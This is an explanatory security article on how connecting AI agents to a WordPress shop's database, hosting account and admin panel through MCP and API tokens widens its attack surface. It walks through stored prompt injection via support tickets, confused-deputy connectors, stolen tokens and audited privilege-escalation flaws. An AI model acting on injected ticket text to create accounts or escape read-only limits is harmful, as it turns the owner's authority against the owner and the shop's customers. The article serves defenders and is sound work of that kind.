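# How giving AI agents access to a website's backend, database and hosting opens it to attackers

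## What an agent reaches when it is connected to a website

A website has public pages that any visitor can open and a backend that visitors never see. The backend includes the database, the files on the server, the account with the hosting company and the password-protected pages where the owner runs the site. For most of the web's history, only people and fixed programs worked in the backend, but since 2025 site owners have also begun to connect AI agents to it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running a database query or editing a file. The owner can ask it in ordinary words to change a price, look up an order or repair a broken page.

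An attacker can try to use the agent to reach anything it can read or change. Connecting an agent therefore enlarges the site's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can try to influence or enter the system. The size of the increase depends on which parts of the site the connection opens and whose permissions the agent uses.

### A small shop and what it runs on

A small online shop might run on shared hosting, where a hosting company puts many customers' sites on one server and gives each customer a separate account. The site runs on WordPress, the most widely used program for managing websites, with the WooCommerce plugin adding products, a basket and orders. Its data is stored in a MySQL database. The owner manages the hosting account through cPanel, a commercial control panel, and wants an agent to update the products and answer the support tickets that customers send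 through a form on the site.

The shop's hosting environment is everything its website runs on. When a customer opens a product page, the request goes first to the web server, a program such as Apache or nginx that handles requests from browsers. The web server returns images and style files as they are. For a WordPress page, it runs server-side scripts written in PHP, which fetch the product's name and price from the database and assemble the page. These scripts make up WordPress itself, its theme and its plugins, and are stored as ordinary files in the hosting account.

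Besides the catalogue, the database holds orders with names and addresses, tickets, the site's settings, and the list of user accounts with their roles and scrambled passwords. The scripts read the database password from the configuration file `wp-config.php`, which also contains the secret keys that WordPress uses to sign login cookies. Many newer applications instead read their passwords from environment variables, which are settings that the server passes to a program when it starts.

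The owner can run all this from two places, the admin panel and the hosting control panel. The admin panel here is the WordPress dashboard, where a user's role decides what the user can do. A Subscriber can do little beyond editing a personal profile, WooCommerce's Shop Manager handles products and orders, and an Administrator can install plugins and create users. The hosting control panel manages the account underneath WordPress. cPanel's *Meridian* describes a redesigned interface that groups the panel's tools into workspaces for websites, email, files, databases, security and performance. Owners also keep a terminal and cron jobs, which are commands the server runs on a schedule.

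Access to one of these parts can give access to the others. An Administrator can install a plugin, which is PHP code that the server will run. Any PHP script in the account can normally read `wp-config.php`, which contains the database login, and so open the database. Anyone who can write to the database's user tables can turn a Subscriber into an Administrator. On a site like this one, an agent given only full database access could therefore gain an Administrator account and use it to run code on the server.

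### How an MCP connection works

A language model produces text, so an agent needs a connector to turn that text into actions on the site. The connector can be a plugin, a web API or, increasingly, an MCP server. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard for offering tools and data to agents that the AI company Anthropic published in late 2024.

The AI application on the owner's computer, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, contains an MCP client. When the client connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs. The application gives this list to the model along with the owner's request. The model writes a call, which contains a tool's name and the input values. The client forwards the call to the server, which carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then writes the next call,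 and this repeats until the job is finished. A server can also offer resources, which are background data, and prompts, which are ready-made templates.

The model does not need to see any password. The owner supplies the credential once, in a configuration file or a browser sign-in, and every later call uses that identity, whatever led the model to make it. The model also reads tool results in the same stream of text as the owner's request, so in the shop's case a support ticket written by a stranger appears beside the owner's instructions.

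### How a WordPress function becomes a tool

WordPress 6.9, released in December 2025, introduced the Abilities API, a uniform way for WordPress and its plugins to declare what they can do. The WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* explains that a developer registers each ability with a name, input and output schemas, a function that performs the action, and a `permission_callback` function that decides whether the current user may run it. For example, an ability for changing a price would take a product number and a new price, check that the user may edit products, and then write the price to the database.

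The MCP Adapter, an official plugin, gives agents access to such abilities through MCP tools. Its default server offers three tools rather than one for each ability: one finds the available abilities, one fetches the details of an ability, and one executes it. If the owner asks for the site's details, the agent uses the first tool to find the ability `core/get-site-info`, then passes that name to the third. The plugin had more than 60,000 active installations on 5 November 2026, according to InstaWP, a WordPress hosting company. Some hosts help customers install it. Pressable, for example, offered a setting that installs the adapter on all of a customer's existing sites and another that installs it on all future ones, according to its *Feature Release*.

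Several checks limit which abilities an agent can use. WordPress keeps abilities private by default, and its default server offers only those a developer has marked as public. "Public" here means visible to connected agents, not open to people without a login. A developer who builds a separate server lists the abilities to expose, and those don't need the mark. The next check is the sign-in to the server as a whole, which is weak by default. According to InstaWP, unless the site sets a stricter rule, the adapter requires only the `read` capability, which every logged-in account has, including Subscribers.

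Access control therefore depends mostly on each ability's `permission_callback`, which runs for the WordPress user the agent has signed in as. Shops usually let customers register accounts, so if a plugin's developer sets the callback to WordPress's shorthand for "always allow", every registered customer can run that ability. The WordPress Developer Blog warns against using this shorthand for anything destructive.

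So the agent acts with the rights of whichever WordPress user the owner picks. The same guide recommends a dedicated user with limited capabilities, especially on live sites, but its sample configurations all sign in as an admin user. An owner who copies them to have the agent change some prices also gives it the right to install plugins and create users. For sites on the internet, the sample also uses an application password, a separate password that WordPress issues for programs. This password works for all of WordPress's web API, not only the MCP address. Even if the adapter offers only three harmless abilities, the configuration file on the owner's laptop contains a password that allows everything else that user can do through the API.

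WordPress itself supplies few abilities so far. Version 6.9 came with three, which return information about the site, the current user and the technical environment. In July 2026, WordPress' *Merge Proposal* (2026) proposed more for reading the site's content and users, which would leave out any fields a user isn't allowed to see. Plugins add many more. *Enable Abilities for MCP* adds 53, including some for managing WooCommerce products, orders and customers, which is roughly what the shop's owner wants. *Agent Abilities for MCP* adds 153. All of them are off until the owner enables them, and their use is tied to a chosen user and logged.

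### Tokens, command lines and browsers

An agent can also send requests to an ordinary web API without MCP, using a token to prove its rights. This is usually a bearer token, a secret string that grants access to anyone who presents it. WooCommerce, for instance, issues keys that each belong to a particular user and allow reading, writing or both. An agent with a read-only key could look up orders for a support reply but not change them.

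Some tokens aren't tied to a particular user. Supabase, a hosted database service popular with people who build sites with AI tools, lets web pages query the database directly. Row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change, protects each customer's data from other customers. Each project also has a `service_role` key, meant for the developer's own server code, that bypasses these rules. Supabase's newer "secret" keys bypass them too. The rules the developer wrote for customers and employees therefore don't apply to an agent that uses one of these keys. If the shop kept its tickets in Supabase, an agent using such a key to answer one customer could read every other customer's tickets, along with any other table the API exposes.

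An agent working on a command line has the rights of the operating-system account it runs under. In shared hosting that is the customer's own account, which owns every file of the site. WordPress has an official command-line tool, WP-CLI, and the MCP Adapter can run through it. The sample configuration for this gives the path to the site and the name of a WordPress user, but no password. Omitting the password is reasonable, because anyone who can run commands as the account's owner can already read `wp-config.php`. But it means WordPress checks the permissions of whichever user the command names. An agent with free use of the shell could name a different user, or bypass WordPress and edit the files directly.

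The last of these routes needs no connector on the site. Some agents operate a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would. If the owner has already logged in to the dashboard, the browser holds a session cookie, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the owner's and gives the agent the owner's full rights. Two-factor authentication does not stop it because the owner has already passed it. The agent has no separate credential to restrict or revoke, and the site's logs record its actions under the owner's name. The same browser may well be logged in to cPanel and the shop's email too.

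### A token for the whole hosting account

Neither of the shop owner's chores requires access to the hosting account. Owners connect it anyway so the agent can do tedious tasks such as publishing a new version, finding out why the site is down, and setting up a subdomain. Hosting companies now encourage this.

Hostinger, a large web host, runs an MCP server at a public address, where a site owner can authorise an agent with a single browser sign-in. The owner can also install the server on their own computer and use either the sign-in or an API token from the account's settings. Hostinger counts 413 operations available through the server, including 68 for virtual servers, 62 for web hosting and 41 for WordPress, and together they reach nearly every part of the hosting environment.

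| Part | What an agent can do through Hostinger's MCP server |
|---|---|
| Files | List them and read most of them; overwrite a site with a new version; delete a site with its databases |
| Scheduled jobs | Create a cron job from a command and a schedule; read its output |
| Database | Create or delete one; change its password; let a remote address, or any address, connect; get a sign-on link to phpMyAdmin, a web page for running queries |
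| WordPress | Install, activate and remove plugins and themes; create temporary links that log the visitor in |
| Server settings | Change the PHP version and options; replace an application's environment variables |
| Domain | Change the DNS records, which direct visitors and email to the right server |

Hostinger takes steps to keep passwords out of the text that the model reads. The operation that reads files refuses credential files, environment variables come back masked, and when the platform creates a database for an application, it writes the new password into the application's settings and never returns it. These protections are useful, but they don't reduce the account's rights. An agent can still use the token to replace a database password it can't read, and a scheduled command runs with the account's own access to the files.

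Hostinger handles dangerous operations in a similar way. The description of the operation that deletes a website tells the model to make sure that the user understands and explicitly confirms, but this instruction does not itself make the server block an unconfirmed deletion. Many AI applications also ask the owner before they use a tool, but a recent change by Hostinger can weaken this protection. Hostinger previously listed a separate tool for each operation. Now the agent sees three: `search`, `execute` and `multi-execute`, the last of which runs up to 20 operations in a row and can feed the result of one into the next. Hostinger made the change because long lists of tools use up the model's working space and lead it to pick the wrong one. But if an application remembers approvals by tool name, an owner who clicks "always allow" after the agent has read a log has also approved the deletion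 of the site.

An owner can install a narrower version of the server, such as one with only the nine DNS operations. This limits the tools the agent finds through that connector, but all versions use the same stored sign-in. The *MCP Server* documentation for adminbolt, another hosting panel, explains that the role chosen at connection determines which tools the assistant sees, while the key's own settings determine which actions are allowed. Only the limits in the key's settings still apply if someone copies the key.

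Independent developers have built connectors for cPanel, which the shop uses. One, listed as *cPanel MCP Server* in Glama's public directory of MCP servers, has 164 tools. They let an agent edit files, manage databases and cron jobs, authorise SSH keys (which allow remote logins), turn off the web application firewall and remove two-factor authentication. The agent needs only one cPanel API token for all of this, and it can create new tokens with full access, so revoking the original might not end its access. A second connector's developer warns on Glama's *cPanel WordPress MCP* page that these tokens cannot be limited to particular features, so whoever holds one can do anything the account can.

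cPanel has since narrowed this somewhat. In cPanel's *138 Change Log*, for the version that came out in August 2026, the company added read-only API tokens and a switch with which hosts can withhold MCP access from particular hosting packages. A read-only token is only as good as the sorting of functions into those that read and those that write, and the sorting takes work. In September cPanel corrected the descriptions of nineteen server-administration functions that it had labelled read-only although they changed the server.

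The same version brought an official MCP connection. According to cPanel's *Connect to MCP*, the account's owner links an account with WebPros, which runs the MCP server, pastes a short configuration into the AI application and signs in through the browser. The agent then works within the connected account's permissions, and cPanel confines it to the account's home directory. Server administrators have a separate tier. Plesk, a rival panel that uses the same WebPros service, also has two levels of access. A user can sign in and give the assistant that user's rights, or an administrator can create a key that reaches every Plesk server in the administrator's WebPros Dashboard. For a web agency with many clients, that one key gives access to all of their servers.

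On a shared server, limiting the agent to the shop's home directory keeps it away from other customers' sites. The limit gives the shop itself little protection, because its scripts, `wp-config.php` and mail are all in that directory.

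## Four ways the access can serve an attacker

An attacker who wants control of the shop could use its agent in four ways. They could write text that the agent will read, send requests to the connector's internet address, steal the agent's credential, or find something unsafe that the agent has left on the site. Security specialists call the study of such routes threat analysis. The analyst starts with what the attacker has and follows what each step makes possible, relying mostly on the software's documentation.

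### Text that the agent reads

The attacker needs no account for this route, only the shop's support form. Suppose someone submits a ticket about a late parcel and adds a paragraph that gives the agent an order. When the owner later asks the agent to answer the new tickets, it fetches this one with the rest. If the model treats the order as part of its task, it makes a tool call to carry it out, and the site accepts the call because it includes the credential the owner supplied.

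Text that works this way is called a prompt injection, or a stored prompt injection if it sits in a database or file until an agent reads it. Besides tickets, it can arrive in product reviews, order notes and the server's access log, because strangers supply text for all of these. The log includes the addresses that visitors requested, and an agent may read it when the owner asks why the site is down.

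Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which a visitor types part of a database command into a form and a badly written script passes it to the database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so the database never runs the input. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive everything as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predict the next one. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training a model to put its owner's instructions first or by marking which text is data. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever prevent such attacks completely.

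The resulting advice is to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker who can get text to the model can use every tool the model can call. If the shop's agent can only change prices and answer tickets, the attacker can change prices and send replies in the shop's name. If the agent signs in as an Administrator and one of its tools creates users, the attacker can have it create an Administrator account for them. The attack may not work every time, since the model's output varies from run to run, but the attacker can easily send another ticket.

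### The confused deputy

This weakness is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes how a compiler, a program that translates source code, destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission.

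The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the extra permission for the system directory, and could not specify which to use for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone added the permission. Blocking the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, which is a single reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

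The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the owner's authority on text that comes partly from whoever wrote the ticket. The agent is harder to fix, though. Tymshare's programmers could find the line where the compiler wrote debugging output and specify which authority to use there, but a model has no such line because it predicts its output from the owner's words and the stranger's words together. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary code outside the model to limit what it can do.

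One rule in the article comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing text from someone should have only that person's privileges. An agent answering a customer's ticket could then look up only that customer's orders. A connector could enforce this much as Hardy suggested, with a tool that accepts no customer number and returns only the orders of the person who sent the ticket.

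### The connector's own address

A connector such as the MCP Adapter has a web address on the shop's own domain, and anyone on the internet can send requests to it. An attacker with no account, or only a customer account, can skip the agent and call the connector directly, so no AI model is involved.

An attacker can usually find the connector's address easily, because a plugin tends to use the same path on every site. Usernames offer little protection, since WordPress doesn't consider them secret and lets anyone view many of a site's users through its web API. If the connector doesn't require a login, a stranger can run its abilities. If it does, but the `permission_callback` for an ability that edits users or site settings approves every request, a customer can become an Administrator, which is called privilege escalation.

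One missing check matters so much because WordPress uses the same database login for every visitor. The database can't distinguish a customer's request from the owner's, so only the check in the PHP code separates them. Without the check, the connector is a classic confused deputy, because it uses the site's full authority on behalf of someone who has almost none. A developer can fix this by adding the check.

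Owners can avoid this exposure with a local connector, which runs on the same computer as the AI application and does not need a public address. An attacker can still steal the credential stored on that computer.

### The credential the agent uses

Someone with a copy of the agent's token can send requests to the site as the agent's user, without involving the agent or its model. The copy might come from the configuration file on the owner's laptop, from a backup, or from a code repository where somebody saved the file by mistake. It might also come from the supplier of an AI tool that stores its customers' credentials. The breach of the hosting company Vercel passed through an AI tool's access.

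For WordPress, the credential is often an application password. According to WordPress' *Application Passwords*, it doesn't work at the login page, and the owner can revoke it without changing the user's main password. WordPress stores it only as a hash, a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, and shows when and from which address it was last used. However, senna765 pointed out in *Invalidate application password*, a request on WordPress's issue tracker, that it has no expiry date. A copy from an old laptop can keep working until the owner revokes it.

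If the password belongs to an Administrator, the intruder can easily get around the block on using it at the login page. The web API lets Administrators create users, so the intruder can add a second Administrator, choose its password, and log in normally. Revoking the stolen password afterwards doesn't remove the new account.

The thief may also be the connector's developer. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines MCP servers that attackers publish under appealing names. The owner copies the suggested configuration into the AI application, and most applications then start the server at every launch without asking again. A malicious server on the owner's laptop can read the credential in its own settings. It also supplies the tool descriptions and results that the model reads, so it can inject instructions without the attacker having to submit a ticket. By August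 2025 more than 16,000 MCP servers were available online, most of them from community developers, and Zhao and colleagues found that the sites listing them had no robust auditing process.

### What the agent leaves behind

An agent that edits files or settings can leave an opening that remains after the owner disconnects the agent. An attacker with only an ordinary visitor's access can then find it, perhaps with an automatic scanner. Sucuri's *The Security Side of AI Website Building* lists weak permission checks, unsafe upload handling and debug pages among the flaws that AI-assisted building can leave on a site. Sucuri sells website protection, and its cases are illustrations rather than a count of incidents, but they describe ordinary mistakes. In one, a team copies AI-generated deployment steps that turn off protections for debugging, then never turns them back on.

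In the shop, the owner might ask the agent to let customers attach photographs to their tickets. If the agent writes an upload script that accepts any kind of file, a visitor can upload a PHP file and then open its address, and the server may run it. If it does, the visitor has a web shell, a script for running commands through the web. The upload script should accept only images, and the server should refuse to run anything in the uploads folder.

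A debug page is a slower route. While investigating an outage, the agent creates a page that prints the site's settings, including the database password, and nobody removes it. A visitor who finds the page can log in to the database if the server accepts outside connections or has a public phpMyAdmin page. The owner has to delete the page and change every password it displayed. With a hosted database such as Supabase, the visitor may not need a password. If the agent creates a table there without row-level security, and the web API exposes the table, anyone with the public key in the site's pages can read its rows and often change them.

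People made all these mistakes before agents existed. These mistakes can now reach a live site in a new way, because an agent can write and publish code for an owner who is unable to evaluate it.

### The lethal trifecta and what it misses

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The shop's agent meets all three conditions, because it can look up orders, reads tickets from strangers and sends replies to the people who wrote them.

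A single connector can supply the whole combination. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a staged attack in which a connector to Supabase did so. Removing any one part prevents the theft, but the channel to the outside is hard to remove completely. A tool that requests a web page or loads an image can send data out in the web address, and so can a link the owner clicks.

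The trifecta describes the ticket route well when the attacker wants data, but not when the attacker wants control, because an injected instruction to create an Administrator works even if no private data leaves the site. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) acknowledges this gap and recommends Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which widens the trifecta's last part, external communication, to include changing anything. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, such as by a person approving its actions.

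The shop's owner could follow the rule by splitting the work between two agents. One would read tickets and draft replies for the owner to send, and the other would update products without seeing anything a customer wrote. The owner would need to be careful with the second agent, because looking up a product's price may also return its reviews, which customers write.

Neither rule covers the other three routes. Someone who copies a token, calls an unguarded connector or finds a forgotten upload script can attack the site without untrusted text or a model. If the product agent reads only the owner's spreadsheet, it satisfies both rules, but the file on the laptop may still contain an Administrator's application password. Meta states that its rule supplements least privilege, the principle of giving an account only the rights its task needs, and does not deal with excessive privileges.

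Hardy's idea leaves out a different case, the stolen token, because the thief has the authority directly and doesn't need a deputy. It does explain the injected agent, the connector without a check and even the upload script, each of which uses the site's authority for a stranger.

### From one component to the others

A small graph shows how control of one part of the shop's hosting environment can lead to control of the rest. Each point is a position an intruder might hold, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first gives access to the second through the software's normal functions, without exploiting a bug.

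| From | To | Why the step is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Database write access | Administrator account | User accounts and roles are rows in the database |
| Administrator account | Code on the server | Administrators can install plugins, which are PHP code |
| Code on the server | Database write access | PHP scripts can read the database login |
| Administrator token | Administrator account | The web API can create users |
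| Hosting account token | Code on the server | The token can publish files and schedule commands |
| Hosting account token | Database write access | The token can manage databases and their passwords |

An agent needs fewer database rights to create an Administrator account than an owner might expect. WordPress explains in its security guide that the database user only needs to read and write data for the site's everyday work, which includes creating users. Even if an owner removes the rights to delete tables or change their structure, an agent with ordinary write access can still add an Administrator. cPanel teaches owners to add one through phpMyAdmin when they have lost their own Administrator rights.

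An intruder with an Administrator account can run code in two ways. One is to install a plugin, which only Administrators can do on a single site, according to WordPress' *Roles and Capabilities*. The other is to edit the PHP files of existing plugins and themes from the dashboard. According to WordPress, this editor is often the first tool an attacker uses after logging in. The `DISALLOW_FILE_EDIT` setting turns the editor off, but an intruder can still run code by installing a plugin.

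An attacker who can run code on the server can read the database login in `wp-config.php` and use it to get back into the database. According to OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, that login typically has full administrative rights over the database. The first three arrows in the table therefore form a loop, and an intruder who gains any one of the three positions can reach the other two.

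A thief with an Administrator's leaked token can run their own code on the shop's site, even though WordPress limits which plugins its web API can install. When WordPress (2020) added plugin installation to the API, it allowed only plugins from the WordPress.org directory, not uploaded files. WordPress' *Plugins*, the current reference, still describes installation by the plugin's name in that directory. But the thief can create an Administrator account and upload their own plugin from the dashboard, or install a directory plugin that runs PHP code stored in the database.

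### What four kinds of access reach

The reach of a position is everything an intruder can get to by following arrows from it. From the administrator token, the arrows lead to an Administrator account, then to code on the server, then to database write access. The next arrow leads back to the Administrator account, so the calculation ends there. The same procedure works for any credential an owner considers giving to an agent.

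| Access | What it gives at once | What the arrows add |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Every order, address and ticket; hashed passwords; any keys that plugins store in the database | Nothing certain; an Administrator account if the intruder guesses its password, or another service if a stored key works there |
| Editor account | All posts and pages, including the right to put JavaScript in them | Nothing certain; an Administrator's powers if an Administrator opens a page containing the intruder's script |
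| Administrator token | Content, users, settings and plugins from the directory | An Administrator account, code on the server and the whole database |
| Hosting account token | Files, databases, scheduled commands and often the domain | An Administrator account, along with any other sites in the hosting account |

An attacker with a read-only database account may not be able to take control of the site. WordPress' *Logging in* explains that the database contains hashed passwords, so the attacker has to guess the originals, whereas someone with write access can replace the passwords. Even without control of the site, the attacker could expose the addresses of all the shop's customers, which may be the worst thing that ever happens to the business. An account limited to the product and ticket tables would expose much less.

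The Editor account is also riskier than its title suggests, because on a single-site installation WordPress lets Editors publish JavaScript, which runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. An intruder could use it to attack the shop's customers without controlling the server. If a logged-in Administrator opens the page, the script can act in the dashboard with that person's rights.

The hosting account token gives the widest access. Hostinger's tokens extend into WordPress, and so do those of ServerAvatar, a server management service that lets an account's API token install plugins on its sites. Control of the domain's DNS records would also let an intruder send visitors and email to another server. The graph has no arrow from the site's own code to the hosting account because whether the code can gain control of the account depends on how the host has set up the server. WordPress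 warns that one compromised site on a shared server can endanger the others, so other customers may also be at risk.

How much an attacker can reach through the same connection depends on how they get in. If the agent has only a few harmless abilities but signs in with an Administrator's application password, an attacker who injects instructions through a ticket can use only those abilities, while a thief who copies the password can reach everything. Limiting the agent's abilities helps only against the injection, while having it sign in as a user with fewer rights helps against both.

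### Possible paths and actual attacks

These arrows don't show how often each step happens. Documentation can establish that an Administrator is able to run code, but not how many intruders became Administrators through an agent. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than thirty attack techniques and reports success rates from earlier studies, including at least 50% for prompt injections that adapt to a model's defences. Those rates come from researchers' tests. Estimating the danger to a shop would also require knowing how many criminals try these attacks and how many sites have vulnerable agents.

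By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection, and the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the flaws. The list shows that the flaw is common in AI products, but it doesn't show how many people have fallen victim to it. A lack of known victims wouldn't be reassuring, though. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes, warns that organisations relax their oversight because nothing went wrong last time, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

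The graph may also make the shop look safer than it is, because it contains only steps that the software allows by design. A bug in a connector can allow an undocumented step, such as one from a customer's account straight to an Administrator's.

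## Flaws found by auditing the software that connects agents

Auditors look for undocumented steps like that one by reading a connector's code, often with the help of a scanning program, and testing suspected flaws on a copy they control. They usually tell the developer first and publish their report after a fix is out. Most published flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. An audit can show that certain versions of a program contain a flaw, but not how many sites ran those versions with the settings the flaw depends on, or whether anyone used it to break in.

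### AI Engine and who may use its MCP server

AI Engine, a WordPress plugin with more than 100,000 active installations, adds chatbots and writing tools to a site and can also act as an MCP server. According to its page in the WordPress directory, *AI Engine*, a connected agent can install plugins, run SQL queries and manage WooCommerce orders and customers, among other things. Anyone who gets into this server therefore has much the same power as an Administrator. The MCP server was off by default in 2025. To turn it on, an owner had to enable the plugin's developer tools and then its MCP module.

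Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) describes a flaw that let anyone with an account on a site use the AI Engine plugin's MCP server, if the site had turned on the MCP module. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, discovered the flaw in May 2025. The function that controlled access to the server approved every logged-in user by default. The site's owner could also set a bearer token, which the plugin compared with the token in a request. But if a request contained no token, the plugin skipped the comparison and applied the default, so setting a token did not keep Subscribers out.

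In a shop that lets customers register, any customer could therefore have used the tool that edits users to make their own account an Administrator. The plugin's developer, Jordy Meow, released the fix in June. The repaired function approves only Administrators by default, and it rejects requests without a token if the owner has set one. Wordfence's figure of 100,000 sites includes every installation of the plugin, and the company did not estimate how many owners had turned on the MCP module.

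The next flaw involved AI Engine's "No-Auth URL" option, which put the bearer token inside the connector's web address so that an AI application could connect with the address alone. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses in a site's web API, leaving out only those that a plugin's developer has marked. Meow had not marked these, so the index displayed the token to anyone who opened it, as Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) explains. A stranger without an account could copy the token and call the same tools as an Administrator, including the one that creates users.

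This flaw, CVE-2025-11749, scored 9.8 for severity, against 8.8 for the earlier one, which required an account. The option was off by default. Emiliano Versini reported the flaw to Wordfence on 4 October 2025, a day after it entered the code, and Meow released a fix on 19 October that keeps the addresses out of the index. Updating the plugin does not protect a token that the index has already displayed, so Wordfence told owners to replace the token as well. A token in a hidden address can still leak, because the web server normally records the address in its access log, which an agent may read.

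In 2026, according to the security company ZeroPath, version 3.4.9 of the plugin added OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let an application into an account. The user logs in to the site and approves the application, and the site issues a token that the application presents with each request. AI Engine checked that the token was genuine, but not that it belonged to an Administrator. A Subscriber could therefore sign in and use a genuine token to call the tools meant for Administrators. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-8719, affecting only that version. Neither company mentions a setting that the flaw depended on, but the faulty code was part of the MCP server, so a site that did not run the server was presumably safe.

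The sign-in flaw repeats the mistake in the 2025 permission check. Both times, the plugin confirmed who the user was (authentication) but did not check what that user was allowed to do (authorisation). Even the repaired code that Wordfence printed in June 2025 had a branch that let in anyone with a valid OAuth token without checking their role. That branch may have been harmless until ordinary users could get such tokens, since ZeroPath dates the flaw to the introduction of the new sign-in.

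Auditors have kept finding flaws of this kind. The ten most recent entries in Wordfence's list for the plugin run from 23 September to 30 October 2026, and six of them have "missing authorization" in their titles. Most have low severity scores. The most serious, CVE-2026-110732, let a stranger register an AI application with the site and take over an Administrator's account. Another let a stranger get text into PHP's error log that could inject instructions into one of the plugin's own AI features. In August, *CVE-2026-15988*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a weakness in the sign-in code that let outsiders create Administrator accounts if an existing Administrator clicked a link. WPScan's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2026) describes a flaw in networks of WordPress sites that let the Administrator of one site take over any account on the network through the MCP tools.

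The length of this list does not show that AI Engine is less secure than its competitors. The plugin is popular, and Wordfence pays people who find flaws in plugins; it paid Versini $2,145, for example. An obscure connector may have no reported flaws because nobody has looked for them.

### The same mistake in other WordPress connectors

Royal MCP, another plugin that connects agents to WordPress, checked the token, but Alessandro Greco and Giovanbattista Ianni of the University of Calabria found that most of its tools did not check what the user was allowed to do. According to WPScan's *Royal MCP &lt; 1.4.26*, which made the flaw public in June 2026, a Subscriber could read private content, list every user with their role, and change or delete other people's content. The catalogue entry, CVE-2026-10750, followed on 1 July. FreshySites' *Royal MCP Plugin Vulnerability (CVE-2026-10750)* gives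 the example of an outside contractor with a minor account who could read private posts by the site's staff.

WPScan does not describe a way for the Subscriber to become an Administrator. It names no setting that had to be on, but the attacker needed an account and a token. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10750*, which collects reports about the flaw, listed no exploitation as of 13 November 2026 and warned that a missing record is not evidence of safety. By contrast, attempts to exploit AI Engine have been recorded.

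Two more plugins made a worse version of the mistake in July 2026. OAuth servers for agents often include dynamic client registration, which lets an AI application register with the site without the owner setting anything up. Wordfence (2026) reports that in the MountDev AI MCP Connector, anyone could register an application this way, complete the sign-in without an Administrator taking part, and receive a token with an Administrator's rights. The AI Copilot plugin did not link its tokens to WordPress users. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9810* (2026), it treated every valid token as an Administrator's session, so a stranger who completed the public sign-in could create users and change their roles.

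| Flaw | Who could use it | What they gained | Setting it depended on | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engine, permission check (June 2025) | Any logged-in user | Administrator role | MCP module, off by default | Version 2.8.4 |
| AI Engine, token in the index (CVE-2025-11749) | Anyone | Administrator-level tools | "No-Auth URL", off by default | Version 3.1.4 and a new token |
| AI Engine, sign-in (CVE-2026-8719) | Any logged-in user | Administrator role | None named | Version 3.5.0 |
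| Royal MCP (CVE-2026-10750) | Any user with a token | Private and other people's content | None named | Version 1.4.26 |
| MountDev (CVE-2026-15015) | Anyone | Administrator-level tools | None named | Version 1.6.2 |
| AI Copilot (CVE-2026-9810) | Anyone | Administrator-level tools | None named | Version 1.5.4 |

A connector can check a user's rights at the entrance to the server and inside each tool. AI Engine relied on the entrance check, so anyone it wrongly let in could use every tool. Royal MCP's entrance check worked, but most of its tools had no check of their own. WordPress's own MCP Adapter also has a weak entrance check, but a properly written `permission_callback` still stops a Subscriber who gets past it. A site owner can compare connectors without reading code by creating a Subscriber account on a copy of the site and using it to try to change a product through each connector.

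### Database connectors that promise read-only access

An owner who only wants an agent to answer questions about orders may choose a connector that offers read-only database access. The database can enforce this limit if the owner creates a database user with read-only permission. Several connectors try to enforce it in their own code, and auditors have found ways around that code.

The best-documented case concerns a server that Anthropic published as an example of how to connect agents to PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes the server's protection against changes to the database. The server ran each of the agent's queries inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which PostgreSQL refuses every change, and then cancelled the transaction.

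The weakness was that the library the server used to talk to PostgreSQL accepted several commands in a single piece of text. The agent's text could include a command that ended the read-only transaction early, and PostgreSQL then ran whatever followed with all the rights of the database user. Datadog Security Labs confirmed this with a demonstration that deleted every table. The person behind the text could be someone other than the owner, such as a visitor talking to a chatbot that uses the connector to look things up.

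Datadog's fix sends each query as a prepared statement, a form in which PostgreSQL accepts only one command at a time, and closes the connection afterwards. Datadog also recommends using a restricted database user, which would have prevented the deletion. But before the fix, the server reused connections between calls, so even a restricted user could have changed a setting, such as the time limit for queries, and made other people's requests fail.

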